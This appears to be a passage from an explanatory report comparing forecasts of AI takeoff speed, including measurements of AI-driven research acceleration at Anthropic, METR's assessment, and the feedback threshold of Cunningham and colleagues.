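*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) is the source of the April 2025 figure and gives a median of about 20 years. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on GATE with Erdil, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he was slightly more bullish, and suggested taking five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecasts. Both men expected explosive economic growth but no intelligence explosion. By then they had left Epoch for a new company, Mechanize. Epoch also lists Barnett as a former employee.

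These forecasts do not group clearly by organisation. Lifland's median of 2035 is much closer to Barnett's range than Barnett's range is to Erdil's dates, although the forecasts are for different events. Lifland and Barnett give similar dates but have different views of takeoff. Lifland expects automated AI research to drive it, while Barnett told Erdil that AI doing ordinary work would matter more than a "country of geniuses in a data center", a popular image for AI researchers working at scale.

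Potlogea and Ho warn against strong confidence either way about whether growth above 30% a year is possible by 2100. They define the extreme positions as giving it less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance. Almost everyone in the argument falls between those limits, and the definition does not distinguish growth that follows an intelligence explosion from growth without one.

### The skill that AI still lacked

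Erdil expected slow progress partly because AI was poor at carrying out plans and adapting them when something went wrong. Nearly everyone can do this, so it rarely seems impressive, but most jobs depend on it. He thought such common skills would be harder for AI than mathematics, a version of Moravec's paradox.

Erdil estimates how hard a skill will be for AI from how much people differ at it. Raising computer chess from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion took about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human brains do not differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution has probably done little to optimise people for chess. Skills that almost everyone shares are more likely to be the result of long optimisation, so they should be harder for AI to match. Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions.

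As an example of slow progress, Erdil mentioned that Anthropic's Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of one early area of a Pokémon game. Claude had instructions from online guides but could not reliably carry them out. Erdil expected its ability to do so to keep improving, but he saw no clear trend to extrapolate and nothing like the pace of improvement in mathematics.

Kokotajlo had identified the same weakness. Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that, in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI mainly needed to get better at long, multi-step tasks. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought increasing it by a few orders of magnitude might be enough.

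METR's time horizon has since shown a trend in at least one kind of long task. In the same interview, from early 2026, Filan put the latest figure at 14 hours for coding tasks that AI completes half the time, and Lifland recalled it was probably about 2 hours a year earlier. This supports Kokotajlo's expectation more than Erdil's, though it is weaker evidence about office work, where success is often harder to check.

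### Concessions and changes of mind

In the March 2025 debate, Erdil conceded that two of his 2023 forecasts had been too cautious. He had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, and now expected this by 2028 or 2029. Even the revised forecast may be too slow, since frontier companies would reach $100 billion a year in early 2027 if the revenue growth that the AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 continued.

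The revenue error changed Erdil's mind more than the mathematics did, because he considers revenue more objective and more relevant to the economy. Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way", since someone who can predict that new evidence will keep bringing their forecast forward should bring it forward now. Erdil replied that he had not changed his forecast often enough to suspect a bias. The following month he moved in the same direction again, giving a median of about 20 years for an event very similar to the one he had put at 30.

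Barnett and Besiroglu had also bet on longer timelines. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them writes that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he had not realised past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed sharply. A related market gave them a 2% chance of winning by 2030. He concedes a point about when AI will reach certain milestones, so a slow takeoff could still follow.

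In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a writer called titotal, with helping to find problems in the original timelines model.

### Disagreements about numbers and about method

Some of the argument is about parameters researchers could measure. Both sides agree that an explosion depends on r and on how well labour can replace experiments, and their ranges overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland derive an r of 4 for part of the process but consider 2 possible, while Erdil and Barnett cannot rule out an elasticity high enough for an explosion. Controlled experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose could narrow these ranges.

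Better measurements would not resolve the disagreement about method. Kokotajlo and Lifland judge how long each step in AI ability would take, while Erdil and Barnett look at what the economy pays for and what has caused growth in the past. Erdil and Barnett have much more data to rely on, but all of it comes from an economy in which people did the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's approach can account for new kinds of AI, but no data can yet confirm their judgements.

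Lifland concedes that current forecasts depend heavily on intuition. He told Filan that this will continue until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what point on it would mean AI can fully automate coding. The AI Futures Project moved slightly towards Erdil's preferred evidence when it added company revenue to its methods in August 2026.

Lifland also wishes more critics would pick the parameter they think is most wrong in his model and explain why. That would work for a dispute about r or research taste, but Erdil and Barnett's main objection is harder to state this way because the AI Futures Model has no parameter for how much AI working in the rest of the economy speeds up AI progress.

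## Measurements that would tell the models apart

Some of these disagreements should show up in data before AI takes over AI research. The models differ on how much AI assistance speeds up research as AI improves, how far software can improve without more compute, and whether AI transforms research or the rest of the economy first.

AI 2027's first multiplier applies only when the superhuman coder arrives, but Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model imply values that can be checked sooner. Coding uplift, which he put at 2 in August, should reach about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. In Davidson's simulation, most of the acceleration comes in the last two years before full automation. GATE predicts hardly any speed-up from AI doing research, because in that model research progress depends only on the research budget.

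Most of the relevant data come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* gave internal figures in June 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* added an outside estimate in November. In the table, a fast takeoff is one like AI 2027's, and a slow one takes many years or depends on the wider economy.

| Observation | If takeoff will be fast | If takeoff will be slow | Latest reading |
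|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI help | Reaches about 5 when AI can do all coding, then keeps rising | Stays low or levels off | About 1.7 at Anthropic in October 2026, from METR's figures |
| Extra research productivity per ECI point | Above about 15% | Below about 15% | About 9%, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate |
| Software gains on a fixed stock of chips | Continue and accelerate | Shrink | No published test |
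| AI's research judgement | Soon passes the best researchers | Lags far behind coding | Better than the researcher's choice in 64% of selected cases at Anthropic |
| Share of research that AI leads | Rises quickly | May also rise quickly, but other tasks hold back progress | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 |
| What AI transforms first | AI research | Ordinary jobs and output | Research at Anthropic is about twice as fast; most executives report no effect on their firms |

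### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct test. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating when companies add no staff or chips. Their answer depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding up the loops gives the total:

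total feedback = s + p × q

- s is the effect of existing software on the discovery of further improvements, leaving AI's help aside.
- p is the effect of more capable AI on the discovery of improvements.
- q is the effect of better software on AI's capability.

Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Suppose s is 0.5, p is 0.3 and q is 2. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, so each 1% gain in software efficiency raises the amount of improvement per month by 1.1%, and the growth rate rises. Without AI's help, the total would be 0.5 and growth would slow.

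To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. The third factor is about 6.5, equivalent to 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. The middle factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

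Nobody has measured that factor, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speedup over the same 16 points.

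The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median answer from 130 research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, thought an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The gain in staff productivity also overstates the gain in total research effort, which includes compute for experiments. And the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

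The 9% estimate may also understate how close the condition is to being met, because it is an average and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first 10 points raised productivity to only 1.5 times its original level and the next 6 raised it to 4 times, the recent gain would be 18% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Tenfold growth implies a return to research of about 2.1 and a threshold of 7%, while 1.5-fold growth implies a threshold of about 40%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

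A METR note by two of the paper's authors calls these numbers "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the threshold is near.

Chan and colleagues likewise judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers' estimates are not independent. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate METR's recent time-horizon trend to mid-2028 and find that AI might by then complete research projects that take people months.

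### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is better evidence than staff surveys because it measures the pace of progress itself. It includes data on models Anthropic had not released. Its main result, a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI, is higher than the company's recent estimates. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

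Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

The choice of models also matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

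A single model can change the trend considerably. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the effect of adding Mythos Preview to Anthropic's index in April. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Based on public models alone, Mythos Preview could still be a single jump rather than the start of a faster trend, but METR's data on unreleased models make that less likely.

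Both kinds of takeoff model allow for a doubling of the pace at some point. What separates them is how quickly the speed-up grows as AI improves, and METR's figures allow a rough calculation:

1. AI help makes capability grow about 1.7 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of that growth, and only software has accelerated, software progress is about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI.
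2. At 1.9 times its earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in the last year.
3. If the whole speed-up developed over those 29 points, each point made software progress about 3% faster.

If doubling research effort doubles the pace of research, this 3% is far below the 15% threshold. Extra effort helps much less in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where the exponent on labour is 0.3. The threshold for the pace of research is then about 5%, which is fairly close to 3% given the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The calculation also averages over a year in which AI's contribution was growing. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

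*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single estimate of the average pace cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Crossing it would matter for safety, but a company could cross it while still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

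Informal staff polls also show a rise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling would meet the 15% condition only if the internal model scored at most about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain Anthropic makes in about two months at the pace METR measured. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

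### Work that AI leads

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) and other news reports. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

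To estimate AI's contribution to its research, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research tasks from its July records into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work. A separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it, so the estimate relies on AI to judge its own contribution.

Even an accurate measure of the share of tasks automated would leave the speed-up uncertain, because the speed-up also depends on how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. In Davidson's simplified formula, automating 26% of tasks makes research 1.35 times as fast if AI only keeps pace with people, and 2.5 times as fast if AI labour is unlimited.

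Counts of code can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

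Cunningham and colleagues explain that AI may improve some algorithms and leave others unchanged, which would produce a "growth spurt" that stops when the unchanged ones become the bottleneck. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. If such code accounts for only part of the cost of training, the speedup for training as a whole could be far smaller.

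The fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on research judgement, so evidence about it would be more informative. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a poor direction, and had Claude suggest a better next step for each. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April. The increase is evidence for a fast takeoff. But Anthropic chose only moments when people had made mistakes, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement overall. Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

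### Evidence that fits both kinds of model

The best score on the ECI has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with companies putting more effort into reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research at that time, so the change is not evidence of an explosion. But it shows that capability can accelerate for other reasons, which makes AI's contribution harder to identify later.

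The AI Futures Project's grading of its scenario also provides little evidence about takeoff itself. In August 2026 the project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But research speed-up was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. By November, after METR's assessment, they put research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in three months suggests that the grade depends heavily on which estimate of the speed-up they use. Most of the graded predictions also concern events before the superhuman coder, when slow and fast takeoffs could look much the same.

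Surveys of current productivity have the same limitation, though their trend may be useful. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Subtracting 1 from each figure, as Kokotajlo does for coding uplift, shows that the gain more than tripled in the first year and would grow by only half in the second. His settings give a coding uplift of about 3.6 in March 2027. The two measures differ, but a coding uplift near 2.5 on that date would count against his forecast.

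A reliable measurement of current uplift might change the forecasts of people who disagree about its size. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author says he would expect advanced AI much sooner if uplift were much higher than he thinks, and guesses that some Anthropic staff would expect it later if uplift were lower than they think.

### Research or the wider economy first

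Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it causes explosive technological progress. So far, AI research has changed first. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated, while few of the executives surveyed report any effect from AI on their firms. This supports AI 2027's order of events, though a doubling of the pace at one company is far from explosive progress.

Research could also accelerate without the rest of the economy following. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. If only narrow capabilities accelerated, the gains on easily checked benchmarks would be real but would not lead directly to superintelligence. Comparing progress on these benchmarks with progress on work that is hard to grade would help show whether broad capabilities are accelerating too.

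### How deliberate slowdowns affect the data

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and several other companies supported him. Anthropic expects its figures on automation to change if companies coordinate a slowdown. Slower progress could then reflect a policy choice rather than diminishing returns.

Even a short pause in training can hide an acceleration. If a company progresses at 1.9 times its earlier pace but stops training for two months of the year, the annual figure falls to about 1.6. When training resumes with ideas researchers developed during the pause, the next model may improve sharply and make the acceleration look larger than it is. A company might also keep training but delay its releases, so outsiders see slower progress than its staff do.

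The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a late milestone would not refute them if companies had paused before reaching it. Forecasters therefore need to know when each pause happened and whether it affected training, internal use of AI or only public releases.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three kinds of data above all:

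- how fast the efficiency of their algorithms is growing, which requires figures for the training compute of models since 2024;
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI that does research;
- how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

They would also like a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. The trial would directly measure the missing factor in their condition. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors, because companies now choose which figures to release.

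Secrecy is a serious obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including important evidence about possible bottlenecks. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

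Repeating METR's measurement would help even if the details stayed secret. If Anthropic's index rises by another 15 points and each point still makes software progress 3% faster, the software speed-up would go from 2.4 to about 3.7. At the 15% threshold, the same rise would take it to about 24 if extra research effort translates fully into faster progress, but only to 4.8 with Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3. METR could easily recognise a speed-up of 24, but with error margins as wide as those in its first assessment, it could not reliably tell 3.7 from 4.8.
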